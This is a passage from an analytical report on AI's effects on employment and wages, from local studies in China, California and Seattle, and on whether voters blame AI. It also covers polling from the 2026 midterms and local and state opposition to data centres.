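The employment-to-population ratio fell by 1.25 percentage points more in a zone at the 75th percentile of AI adoption than in one at the 25th, and average wages fell by 3% more. The losses were mainly in manufacturing and low-skill services, and among middle-skill workers. The affected workers resemble those hurt by earlier automation more than they resemble the office workers who rank highest on current exposure scores.

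The employment effect is surprisingly large, given that the comparable gap for Chinese imports from 2000 to 2007 was 0.8 points and Huang's period ends before ChatGPT was available. Industries that adopted AI early in both Europe and the United States probably also adopted other software, and the instrument would not separate its effects from those of AI. Huang finds that later AI adoption does not predict how zones fared between 1980 and 2010. This makes it less likely that older trends explain the result, but it does not rule out other technologies that spread after 2010.

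To estimate a national effect, Huang builds a model in which firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI and can then produce more cheaply. AI takes over some tasks, which reduces employment most in the zones that adopt it. But lower costs also raise incomes and cut prices, so people throughout the country spend more on other things, including work that AI cannot do. Comparing zones does not measure that benefit, because every zone receives it.

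In the model, the national effect depends on how much money AI saves. If the savings are small, firms replace workers without making the country much richer, and employment falls. If they are larger, extra spending can create more jobs than AI removes. For savings of up to 30%, each additional adopter per thousand firms changes the national employment rate by −0.20 to +0.15 percentage points and wages by −0.8% to +1.0%. AI could therefore increase employment nationally while the places that adopt it most fall behind.

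The size of these national effects is harder to believe than the mechanism. In the same calculation, one more adopter per thousand firms raises national output by 2.3% to 5.5%, which is implausibly large. The local estimates Huang used to set the model's parameters may therefore include the effects of changes other than AI.

### Neighbourhoods in Beijing

In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used five language models to score the tasks in Chinese occupations for exposure to generative AI, then matched the scores to about 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. Exposure was highest in central districts with many technology and finance jobs.

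He and colleagues measured each neighbourhood's exposure to AI in 2018 and compared how advertised wages changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each standard deviation of exposure, wages fell by about 13% relative to less exposed neighbourhoods. The estimate was slightly larger after accounting for the pandemic, the property slump and China's crackdown on technology companies. Highly exposed neighbourhoods continued to attract educated workers while wages there stagnated. They suggest that AI made skilled tasks easier for other people to do, and that more graduates were competing for the work that remained.

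The timing gives some reason to doubt that AI caused the fall in wages. Wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The formal test shows no significant earlier difference in trends, but it covers only two earlier years, and the estimates for both are consistent with a slow relative decline. OpenAI also did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China when it launched, so any immediate effect would have had to come through other models or employers' expectations. The relative fall in wages was about 17.5% in 2023, but by 2024 it had shrunk to about 10% and was no longer statistically significant.

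He and colleagues also try a shift-share instrument. It gives a much larger effect but fails the test for earlier trends, and they advise caution in using it.

The study provides stronger evidence of local wage losses than of job losses. But the wage result covers jobs advertised in a neighbourhood, and many of the people who take them live elsewhere in Beijing. The wage losses may therefore be much less concentrated when mapped by where workers live.

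### California's unemployment claims

California has tried to detect AI layoffs as they happen. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes a monthly tracker that counts new claims for unemployment benefits by the AI exposure of each person's last job. People select their occupation from a list when they apply, and the tracker scores it for both potential exposure and observed use of Claude. Occupations with scores in the top quarter count as highly exposed.

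California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) showed no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations through May 2026. These occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims from 2023 to 2025, compared with 27.8% from 2017 to 2019, and Hyman and colleagues do not find a statistically significant increase. More recently, the tracker's three-month average of highly exposed claims fell in October by 1.3% on the first measure and by 2.0% on the second.

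In the San Francisco Bay Area, by contrast, unemployment claims from workers in highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and remained elevated relative to the rest of the state. Across California, highly exposed workers with a bachelor's degree filed about 13,000 claims a month in November 2022, more than 22,000 in July 2023 and about 16,000 in May 2026.

The 2023 peak is probably weak evidence of an AI effect, because it came soon after ChatGPT's release and during the technology industry's post-pandemic cutbacks. Average exposure among Bay Area claimants had also begun to rise several months before the release. In May 2026, claims from exposed graduates were still about 23% above their November 2022 level, and Hyman and colleagues find this persistence harder to attribute to the pandemic.

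Six employers that had publicly linked mass layoffs to AI provided a test of whether the tracker could detect AI layoffs. Benefit claims from their former workers rose sharply in the week of the layoffs, especially in highly exposed occupations, and about 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. This is good evidence that exposed workers claim benefits when they lose their jobs, but it relies on the employers' own explanations for the layoffs.

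The tracker's main weakness is that it cannot count people whom employers never hired. It also misses self-employed people and the many young workers who have not worked long enough to qualify for benefits. If AI's main effect so far has been to reduce entry-level hiring, a count of claims will miss most of that effect.

### Seattle and the San Francisco Bay Area

Seattle and the Bay Area are both highly exposed to AI, but their economies had begun to diverge by 2026.

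State figures in *Tech job postings plunge 44% in the Seattle area as competition surges* (Clarridge, 2026) show that information-sector employment in King County, which contains Seattle, fell by 12.4% after December 2022. The sector includes much of the technology industry. Statewide, it shrank by 8.3%, from 175,200 jobs to 160,700 in September 2026. Online advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs in the Seattle area fell by 44% between September 2022 and September 2026, while the number of potential candidates for those jobs in the state's unemployment system rose from 900 to 3,747.

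Technology companies filed at least 34 layoff notices in Washington state in the year to September 2026, covering up to 10,506 workers. *How the AI race is impacting Seattle's economy* (Iowa Public Radio, 2026) reports that Microsoft has since made its largest-ever buyout offer, to 60,000 people, a quarter of its workforce. Neither figure measures jobs lost in Seattle, because the notices give a maximum, workers can decline a buyout, and Microsoft's offer includes people far from Seattle.

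The lost jobs were unusually well paid. Washington's information workers earned an average of $290,455 in 2025, about three times the state average. At that rate, the 14,500 lost jobs paid about $4.2 billion a year. A study for the state's technology industry association estimates that each technology job supports three others, which would put another 43,500 at risk. That figure is probably too high, because many laid-off workers find new jobs or keep spending from savings and severance pay.

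The Bay Area had large layoffs too. CapRadio's *Why Bay Area tech layoffs aren’t raising recession fears — yet* (2026) reports that Meta planned to cut 3,000 local jobs starting in July 2026, while Oracle and LinkedIn each announced more than 500 cuts. But Sarah Bohn, an economist at the Public Policy Institute of California, said that layoffs were slower than in 2022 and that many laid-off workers soon found other jobs. She described regional employment as stagnant over the previous year.

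San Francisco also has the companies profiting most directly from AI. *AI wealth fuels San Francisco's housing boom* (Schlosser, 2026) reports research by the property company Redfin, which found that OpenAI and Anthropic were driving a housing recovery there while Seattle's market stalled amid job cuts. Spending by the two companies' employees probably supports other local jobs, but a housing boom can hide job losses among people who do not work for AI companies. It also raises housing costs for laid-off programmers who rent.

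Exposure scores would not have predicted this difference, because they leave out the income from building AI. Two cities with similar scores can fare quite differently if one has the leading AI companies and the other has older technology firms that are cutting staff.

### Other explanations

Pandemic over-hiring explains much of the decline in 2022 and 2023. Technology companies expanded rapidly when people worked and shopped from home, then cut back. Brookings cites a study by Iscenko and Millet in which job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall faster than those in other occupations in 2022, though ChatGPT was not released until the end of that year. King County's figures start near the end of the boom, which makes the later fall look larger.

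Over-hiring is a weaker explanation for what has happened since. A company that hired three years' worth of staff in one year should resume normal hiring once its workforce is back on trend. Burning Glass estimates that white-collar employment is 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend, but the end of over-hiring should only return employment to that trend. The report still lists over-hiring as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates.

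High interest rates discourage companies from borrowing to expand, which could explain a general slowdown in hiring. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links that month's weak hiring to elevated rates and inflation. But high rates do not easily explain why young people in exposed occupations fared worse than their peers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that this gap remains when they account for exposure to interest-rate rises. The 2025 version of their paper also adjusted for shocks to each firm, so a company that cut all hiring equally would not have produced the gap.

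Some of that gap probably has causes other than AI. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, which suggests that demand for young graduates has weakened more generally. Some of it also began before generative AI. The researchers describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

Companies may also be cutting staff to pay for data centres. Those cuts would not count as displacement, because AI would have caused them without doing the former employees' work. Jeff Bellisario of the Bay Area Council Economic Institute told CalMatters that the technology industry was growing through data centres and AI rather than by adding staff. Such cuts could explain much of what happened in Seattle, but they are a poor explanation for the national gap among young workers, which remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms.

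Offshoring is harder to rule out because someone in India may be able to do a job that an employee in Ohio can do from home. Fairlie and Wu find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people in an occupation could work remotely, which is consistent with offshoring but also with other explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap they identified remains after accounting for remote work, so offshoring is unlikely to explain all of it.

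Each explanation predicts a different pattern, but testing them requires more detailed data than the local studies have:

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work | Hiring falls after an employer adopts AI, mainly for the tasks it automates | Dates and uses of AI by employer, linked to payrolls |
| Earlier over-hiring | Cuts are largest where staff grew fastest in the pandemic, and end when employment returns to trend | Each employer's headcount since before 2020 |
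| Interest rates | Companies that depend on borrowing cut most, and hiring recovers when rates fall | Debt and hiring by employer |
| Data-centre spending | Companies building data centres cut staff even in jobs AI cannot do | Investment and layoffs by company and occupation |
| Offshoring | The same employers hire for similar work abroad | Headcount by occupation and country |

Hyman and colleagues say the main information missing in California is data on employers' adoption of AI. Researchers have better data on this in Denmark. A 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which Hyman and colleagues cite, used Danish administrative records and found that firms adopting AI did not significantly change their employment. This is evidence against large early effects, but AI has improved a great deal since then, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones.

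Employment in the outsourcing centres of India and the Philippines could help show whether American customer service and programming jobs are being lost to offshoring or to AI. If American companies are moving the work abroad, employment in these centres should grow as American employment falls, whereas both should fall if AI is doing the work. Huang cites a 2023 study by Copestake and co-authors, which found that AI adoption reduced overall hiring in Indian workplaces. The study predates most business use of generative AI and compares workplaces rather than cities, so it cannot show whether any outsourcing centre is now in decline.

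## Whether workers and voters blame AI

Economists with payroll records for millions of people still disagree about why employers are hiring fewer young graduates. A graduate whose applications go unanswered has much less information, so people who lose work to AI may not blame AI.

What people blame for job losses affects what they ask for. Suppose an insurance company uses AI to do most of its paperwork and lays off 200 clerks. Clerks who think the work went to India may want a tax on offshoring. Those who blame the company may want a union or better severance pay, and those who blame the economy may vote against whoever is in office. Only the clerks who blame AI have a direct reason to want limits on it. The governing party might lose the same number of votes in each case, but the consequences for AI policy would be very different.

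Mass layoffs can be easier to attribute to AI than reduced hiring. When an employer publicly links a mass layoff to AI, as six did in the California claims data, workers have someone or something to blame, even if the explanation is wrong. Reduced hiring, probably AI's main effect so far, is not announced, and the people it affects have no former colleagues to compare experiences with.

### Blame for earlier automation

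Workers who lost out to earlier machines often seem to have blamed something other than the machines. According to *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025), Nicole Wu's *Misattributed blame?* (2022) shows that workers attribute their economic insecurity to trade and immigration rather than to automation, which sustains support for economic nationalism.

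Misplaced blame could help explain why Europeans exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right, which campaigns against immigration more than against automation. It is unlikely to fully explain the pattern, which held after researchers controlled for nativism and attitudes to globalisation.

Warning people about automation does not seem to change their politics much either. Baobao Zhang's *No rage against the machines* (2022) found that the threat of automation did not change policy preferences. Anil Menon and Zhang later tested messages that gave different dates for the arrival of advanced AI, and these also failed to change what people wanted from government. They called the 2025 version of their paper *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*

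These results may already be out of date, because people learn whom to blame partly from politicians, executives and the news. Antoniades and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shir Raviv, which found that public figures rarely mentioned technological unemployment in the period after ChatGPT's release. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes a November 2026 webinar where speakers complained that technology executives kept warning the public about job losses. A worker who has heard such warnings for a year can readily blame AI for a layoff, whether or not AI caused it.

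Antoniades and colleagues also point to Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on the threat of technological unemployment and did not attract broad support. This is weak evidence because Yang was only one candidate, he was little known, and his campaign ended more than two years before most voters had used a chatbot.

### What survey experiments can show

Much of the research on AI and political attitudes uses survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give respondents different information or scenarios and compare their answers. Beatrice Magistro, Sophie Borwein and co-authors have published several studies of attitudes to automation and AI. One tests whether information about trade-offs changes demand for policies on job loss. Another looks at how populist and ethno-nationalist rhetoric about workplace technology affects support for candidates. A third asks whether attitudes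 to AI and to globalisation have common origins. Antoniades and colleagues conclude from this work that AI makes some workers feel economically insecure, but they consider it unclear whether this insecurity would change elections or policy.

They also object that much of this research involves asking people to imagine losing their job to AI. Stephen Chaudoin and Michael-David Mangini, who studied reactions to robots and foreign competition, found that such framing can heavily shape the answers. Because respondents are given the cause of the job loss, their answers can show how people react once they are sure that AI took their job. After a real layoff, workers are usually unsure whether AI was the cause.

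Suppose that imagining the loss of a job to AI raises support for restricting AI by 30 percentage points. If only one in five workers who lose their jobs to AI would blame it, and the others do not change their minds, support among displaced workers would rise by 6 points. An experiment could be more realistic if it described a layoff without giving the cause and asked respondents who or what was responsible.

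Survey experiments can also understate the reaction. Reading a paragraph about automation is much milder than losing a salary, so it may leave people's politics unchanged. Antoniades and colleagues apply their objection unevenly. They say observational evidence offers little support for a backlash, but one of the studies they cite for this is Menon and Zhang's, which they elsewhere list as a survey experiment.

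### AI hiring and the 2024 election

Antoniades and colleagues studied votes instead of responses to survey scenarios. They compared the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections in 2,715 American counties and found that Democrats did better where employers had begun to ask for more AI skills. A one-standard-deviation increase in demand for these skills raised the Democratic share of the vote by 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 2.2 to 4.6. Researchers found the opposite for robots and Chinese imports.

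The study offers two explanations. Voters may have rewarded President Joe Biden's party for a strong local job market, a behavior political scientists call economic voting. AI jobs may also have attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic. The study calls this a composition effect because it changes who lives in a county rather than how anyone votes.

The measure of AI hiring comes from millions of online job advertisements:

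*ΔAIᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ,₂₀₂₃ − aᵢⱼ,₂₀₁₉) × (Eᵢⱼ ÷ Eᵢ)*

- ΔAIᵢ is the growth of AI hiring in county i.
- aᵢⱼ is the share of advertisements for occupation j in county i that mention AI skills, in the year shown.
- Eᵢⱼ is the number of full-time workers in county i who were in occupation j in about 2009.
- Eᵢ is the total number of full-time workers in county i at that time.

Antoniades and colleagues present their measure as AI's contribution to labour market tightness, the number of vacancies per job seeker. But the number of job seekers cancels out in their calculation, leaving only the share of job advertisements that mention AI. That share can rise while the job market gets worse. For example, if total advertisements in a county fall from 1,000 to 500 while the number that mention AI stays at 10, the share doubles from 1% to 2%.

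The design also differs from the shift-share studies of imports, which relied on national or foreign changes that events in one town could hardly cause. This study uses changes in each county's own job advertisements. A county that opens a university campus may advertise more AI jobs and also gain Democratic voters, without either causing the other. The study reduces this problem by comparing counties within the same congressional district and controlling for education, race, industry, robots, imports and the pandemic, but it cannot account for everything that makes one county in a district grow faster than its neighbour.

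The effect is also suspiciously large. One standard deviation is only about 0.1 percentage points, or one more AI job advertisement in every thousand, and it is hard to see how that could change the votes of 34 people in every thousand. AI job advertisements more likely mark places that were changing in other ways. The list of "AI" skills includes Kubernetes and Splunk, which are general software tools, and "automation systems", which could describe work in a factory. Antoniades and colleagues find similar results with a broader definition that includes software jobs, but this doesn't settle whether AI or technology work in general is responsible.

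There may be errors in the voting data too. The Democrats' national vote share fell between 2020 and 2024, but the study's summary figures show it rising by 5 points in the average county and by 71 points in one county. If such errors are larger in urban counties, which also advertise more AI jobs, they could produce a false link between AI hiring and Democratic votes. The unadjusted Democratic gains also don't rise steadily with growth in AI hiring. They average 5.1, 4.9, 4.6, 3.2 and 7.5 points across the five equal groups of counties, ordered from least growth to most.

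As a check, Antoniades and colleagues repeated the analysis for 2016 to 2020, before ChatGPT's release, when AI should have had little effect. The estimate for the Democratic vote share was a statistically insignificant 0.4 points, which supports the study. But counties with more AI hiring were already 2.7 points more likely to flip to the Democrats, a statistically significant difference, compared with 6.4 points in the main period. Something other than generative AI was probably helping Democrats in some of these places.

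Evidence for the two explanations is mixed. In a large national survey, moderates and independents in places with more AI hiring reported less unemployment, viewed the economy more favorably and were more likely to approve of Biden, which fits economic voting. To test the composition effect, the study followed about 5,900 people from 2020 to 2024. Those who moved to districts with more AI hiring were more likely to have a higher education but no more likely to be Democrats. The data therefore support only the first half of the composition argument, that AI jobs attract graduates.

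Even if the result is right, it has two plausible explanations, because the Democrats were both the party of the left and the party in office. Economic voting should help whichever party holds the White House, while an influx of graduates should help the Democrats regardless of who is president. The 2028 election should help separate these explanations, since Republicans will then be in office.

The study also measures hiring rather than displacement, so a company that recruits ten machine-learning engineers and dismisses a hundred clerks would raise its county's score. Antoniades and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They describe their results as the initial phase of AI adoption and expect voting patterns to change if white-collar workers begin to lose jobs. By the logic of economic voting, moderates would then turn against the president's party.

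Voters could respond to AI's economic effects without blaming AI. Average scores for Google searches about AI were between 66.9 and 67.3 in all five groups of counties, regardless of how fast AI hiring grew. Voters where it grew fastest therefore do not seem to have paid more attention to the technology. If they changed their votes, they were probably responding to the local economy. Displacement could produce the reverse reaction, making a party lose an election without giving the winners evidence that voters wanted action on AI.

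### Public opinion on AI and jobs

Americans are worried about AI in general. In a September 2026 poll of more than 7,000 adults by NBC News (2026), 70% were more worried than excited about it. Later that month, the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought the technology was moving too quickly and 8% thought it was moving too slowly. The share who thought it was moving too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. In another September poll, half of voters thought AI was moving too quickly, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026).

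Support for regulation is nearly as broad. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from May in which 65% of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The figure was 53% among Republicans, 73% among independents, and about the same among Democrats as among independents.

Jobs are a large part of this concern, but polls seldom measure fear of job loss directly. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said protecting American workers should be a very or extremely important aim of the government's AI policy, with similar shares in both parties. Few people would say workers do not deserve protection, and respondents did not have to say what they would give up for it. About half also gave high priority to promoting innovation, which some worker protections would slow.

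In Michigan, young union members told Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, that they feared for the careers they were just starting. Some worried about taking on debt to learn skills that AI would make useless. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, heard similar fears from students there, including skilled programmers. Mills reports both accounts. They fit the payroll evidence that reduced hiring has mostly affected the young, but neither describes a representative sample.

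People who are worried about AI do not agree on which party would handle it better. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but people who disapprove of a president do not necessarily trust the opposing party.

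### Popular rules and few AI voters

AI was the main reason for very few votes in the 2026 midterm elections. In a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, one percent of respondents said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option, according to the firm's founder, Brent Buchanan. But when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, the same respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

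Other polls show the same contrast. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll in which 3% of voters called AI data centres the country's most important issue. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported in September that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December but still far below the cost of living and jobs. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters.

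| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election (Mills) | AI drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC, October (Reason) | AI data centres are the most important issue | 3% |
| Navigator Research, September (Boudreau) | AI is a policy priority | 16% |
| Exit polls, November (CBS News) | Data centres were a major factor | Over 50% |

These figures are compatible because the polls asked different questions. Of 100 voters who each care about prices, health care, immigration and AI, 55 might call AI a major factor and 90 might say the same of prices when rating each issue separately. If they can choose only one issue, nearly all of the 55 may choose prices or health care, leaving one or two who choose AI. Voters can rate every issue as important, but a single-choice question records only their largest concern.

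Some voters who gave other answers may also have been worried about AI. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that economic matters concerned voters most, and someone who fears that AI will take their job could reasonably answer "jobs" or "the economy". Reason makes a similar argument about data centres, which many people associate with higher electricity bills and so with the cost of living. The 1% figure is therefore a poor estimate of AI's total influence on the election. It better measures how many people treat AI as a voting issue in its own right, and those are the voters a politician would most fear losing over an AI bill.

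Even a strong concern can also change few votes if the candidates agree about it or if voters care more about their party. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Reason magazine suggests that by November candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, but this comparison could mislead because campaigns may have tried the message mostly in seats they were already struggling to win.

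Politicians have drawn much bolder conclusions. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who is sponsoring AI rules, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that candidates who promised such rules won, citing the exit polls and local votes on data centres. The exit polls don't support a conclusion that strong. A voter may oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity prices and have no opinion on testing AI models. Democrats also had an advantage on almost every other issue. Buchanan's view that AI decided few votes fits the evidence better, but that doesn't mean voters are indifferent.

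Even 1% of voters could decide a close seat, much as a shift of about 1 point from import competition could decide a close state. But most of them would have to favour the same side, and many would have to switch from the party they would otherwise have supported. Without such voters, a legislator faces little electoral risk in either supporting AI rules or abandoning them.

### Whether fear follows exposure

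Muro and colleagues believe that worry about AI is strongest where exposure is highest. In a passage that Bove quotes, they call exposed Democratic counties "hotbeds for some of the AI era's most agitated voters". No pollster seems to have compared fear of job loss across places with different levels of exposure, and the indirect evidence is mostly against a close connection between exposure and worry.

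Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think AI is moving too fast. Greater worry in exposed cities could explain this, but partisanship could explain it equally well, since a Republican president has argued against slowing AI down. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on protecting workers, where a difference in exposure should matter most. Persily also saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in their votes to restrict data centres.

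People also fear kinds of automation that the usual exposure scores leave out. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his greatest concern about AI was people losing their jobs, including him. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. Measures based on chatbots would not include that threat, and maps of office work would show little risk in his town.

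Even if fear rose in exact proportion to exposure, the pattern would be hard to detect in an ordinary national poll. The ten commuting zones most exposed to AI have only about 1.2 times the average exposure, so if half of people in an average zone feared for their jobs, 60% would in those ten. The AP-NORC poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points for all 2,140 respondents, but the margin for a group of 200 would be about 9.5 points, which would make a 10-point gap barely distinguishable from chance. Researchers would need to combine many polls or survey the most exposed places separately.

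Most people have so far heard about AI job losses from the news and from executives, and those warnings reach every region. Widespread fear makes a national backlash easier to imagine than a regional one, which fits Leicht's argument that AI job losses will dominate politics only if people everywhere know somebody affected. But when worry is equally common in San Jose and rural Minnesota, representatives from neither place have a special reason to lead a campaign against AI.

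This could change if actual job losses became concentrated in particular regions. In Europe, import competition moved even workers with secure jobs towards the radical right. For AI to have a similar effect, job losses would have to be large enough for neighbours to notice, and there would have to be a believable local explanation for them. Vacancies that employers quietly leave unfilled don't meet either condition. Data centres are much easier to see and to blame, but many are being built in rural areas with few office jobs exposed to AI, so some of the fiercest local opposition to AI may come from places where it threatens relatively little work.

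## Opposition to data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Data centres house the computers that train and run AI models, and the largest can need hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Opposition is organised, often successful and common in both parties, which makes it the clearest example so far of a backlash against AI. But people seem to oppose data centres mostly for reasons other than fear of losing work.

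### An easier target than a layoff

A proposed data centre has a specific site and developer, and usually needs approval from a council or county board. Residents can work out how it would change the land near their homes without understanding how AI affects the labour market. They also tend to hear about it before construction starts, when nobody's job depends on it yet.

A clerk who loses a job to AI is in a much weaker position than residents who oppose a data centre, and may not know that AI was the cause. Managers at a distant head office made the decision without needing council approval, and a local vote could not bring the job back even if the whole town blamed AI.

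People who live near a data centre bear most of its drawbacks, while people everywhere use the AI it runs. However, *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) cites studies in which private employment rose by 3.5% to 5% over five to six years in counties that received their first large facility. In a county with 20,000 private-sector jobs, that would be 700 to 1,000 more. But the lasting benefit depends heavily on how dense the local economy already is and whether other facilities follow, so a small town has some reason to doubt the developer's promises. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) describes even residents of ailing industrial towns as sceptical.

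### The November votes

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia, covers 41 ballot measures. Voters sided against data centres on 40 of them, passing 27 that restricted or criticised data centres and defeating 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them. More than half of the measures were in Ohio.

| State | Restrictive or critical measures passed | Supportive measures defeated |
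|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 15 | 6 |
| Illinois | 2 | 5 |
| Maine | 4 | 0 |
| Kansas | 3 | 0 |
| California, Florida, Wisconsin | 1 each | 0 |
| Nevada, New Jersey | 0 | 1 each |

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres, which is a milder result than a vote in favour of a data centre.

Most of the successful measures were strict. Five banned data centres outright, twelve banned large ones or allowed only narrow exceptions, and three imposed six-month moratoria. Others required voter approval or financial guarantees. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters rejected four proposals to rezone residential land for development. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, including seven of the 13 that failed.

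Places usually vote on data centres because someone has proposed one or started a campaign against them, so these results do not represent the country. But voters also favoured limits in all six local contests held before 3 November, and national polls show opposition too. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, a survey from March 2026, 71% of adults opposed building a data centre locally, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear power plant.

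Majorities in both parties were opposed, though 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed compared with 39% of Republicans. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (National Security Institute, University of Virginia, 2026), a June survey of more than 3,200 adults, also found majority opposition among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The gap between the parties may be growing. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported in July that attitudes had become more polarised over six months.

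### Governors change course

Local governments have less power than the November results might suggest. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Hill County approved the first data centre moratorium in Texas in May 2026, then rescinded it a month later after a developer sued for $100 million. Hood County rejected two proposed moratoria after a state senator warned that the county had no authority to impose one.

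In June, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, asked the legislature to make data centres pay for their own grid connections, recycle their cooling water and give up their sales-tax exemptions (The Real Deal, *Abbott targets data centers with surprise push for statewide regulations*, 2026). *Abbott calls for ban on data center development in rural Texas* (Goldenstein and Guo, 2026) reports that by the end of the month he wanted a ban in rural areas. On 3 August he ordered the state's utility regulator and grid operator to audit every data centre seeking a connection, and to let none proceed until the audit was finished. *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, describes the order as a pause rather than a prohibition.

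President Trump called the Texas pause a mistake. Governor Greg Abbott defended it by citing the power grid and water supply (Jones, 2026, *Texas Gov. Abbott defends data center pause*). Within days, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon had pledged to address concerns about their energy and water use (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Greg Abbott touts tech company cooperation*). In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, had already imposed a year-long pause on building the largest data centres.

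Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also changed direction, a year after welcoming a $20 billion Amazon investment in AI campuses (PhillyVoice, 2026). In August he signed *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026), which covers new permit applications for projects that would draw more than 25 megawatts. The state's environmental department may issue these permits only after the developer has obtained all local zoning approvals. Only developers who sign a binding agreement to meet the governor's standards can have their applications reviewed before then. The order also removes data centres from the state's fast-track permit programme and forbids state agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements about them.

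The order makes a slow or hostile township a bigger obstacle to data centres, though it is not a moratorium. Its stated reasons are energy costs, noise, air and water, and do not include the displacement of workers by AI. It cites an estimate that data centres accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions in which the regional grid operator, PJM, paid power plants to be available.

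### How much is about jobs

Opponents of data centres mostly cite resource use and effects on the local area. When Gallup asked people in April to explain their views in their own words, half of opponents mentioned excessive use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Most of the remaining objections were to AI itself, and these would include other concerns besides job loss.

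Jobs are more commonly a reason to support a data centre than to oppose one. In the same survey, 55% of supporters mentioned job opportunities. The National Security Institute likewise found "jobs" among supporters' most common words, while opponents in both parties used it far less often than "water" or "power".

Opposition to data centres does not match exposure to AI. If fear for office jobs were the main motive, graduates and high earners should be more opposed than other people, because more of them do exposed work. Gallup found no meaningful difference by education, income or whether people lived in cities. Opposition was lowest in the West (63%), which includes San Jose, San Francisco and Seattle, and highest in the Midwest (76%).

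Electricity bills may also matter less than governors' speeches suggest. Opposition was 26 points higher among people who worried about the environment than among those who did not, but only 8 points higher among people who worried about the supply and cost of energy than among those who did not. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, which also found that expectations about quality of life mattered more than power prices.

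It is harder to tell how much people are objecting to the AI industry. Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who designed the Salata survey, concluded that Americans judge data centres much as they judge other large industrial projects. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (October 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In a randomised experiment comparing data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants, people seemed to weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but to judge data centres by their opinion of AI companies in general.

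Opinion may have changed in the year between the two surveys, or the different comparisons may have produced different answers. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that views worsened between January and September 2026, which makes a real change plausible. Even so, negative views of AI companies could reflect dislike of their wealth, distrust of their products or fear of unemployment, and the experiment does not separate these.

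Opponents' stated reasons could understate their concern about jobs. A zoning board can usually refuse a project because of noise or water use, but not because its computers might replace accountants in another state, so an opponent who fears for their job has good reason to talk about water instead. This incentive is weaker in an anonymous poll than at a public hearing. Researchers could test the motive better by describing the same building to everyone, but telling some people that it would run office-automation software and others that it would store films. If fear of job loss matters, the first group should be more opposed. On present evidence, fear of job loss is a minor motive in most places.

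### Where the sites and the exposed jobs are

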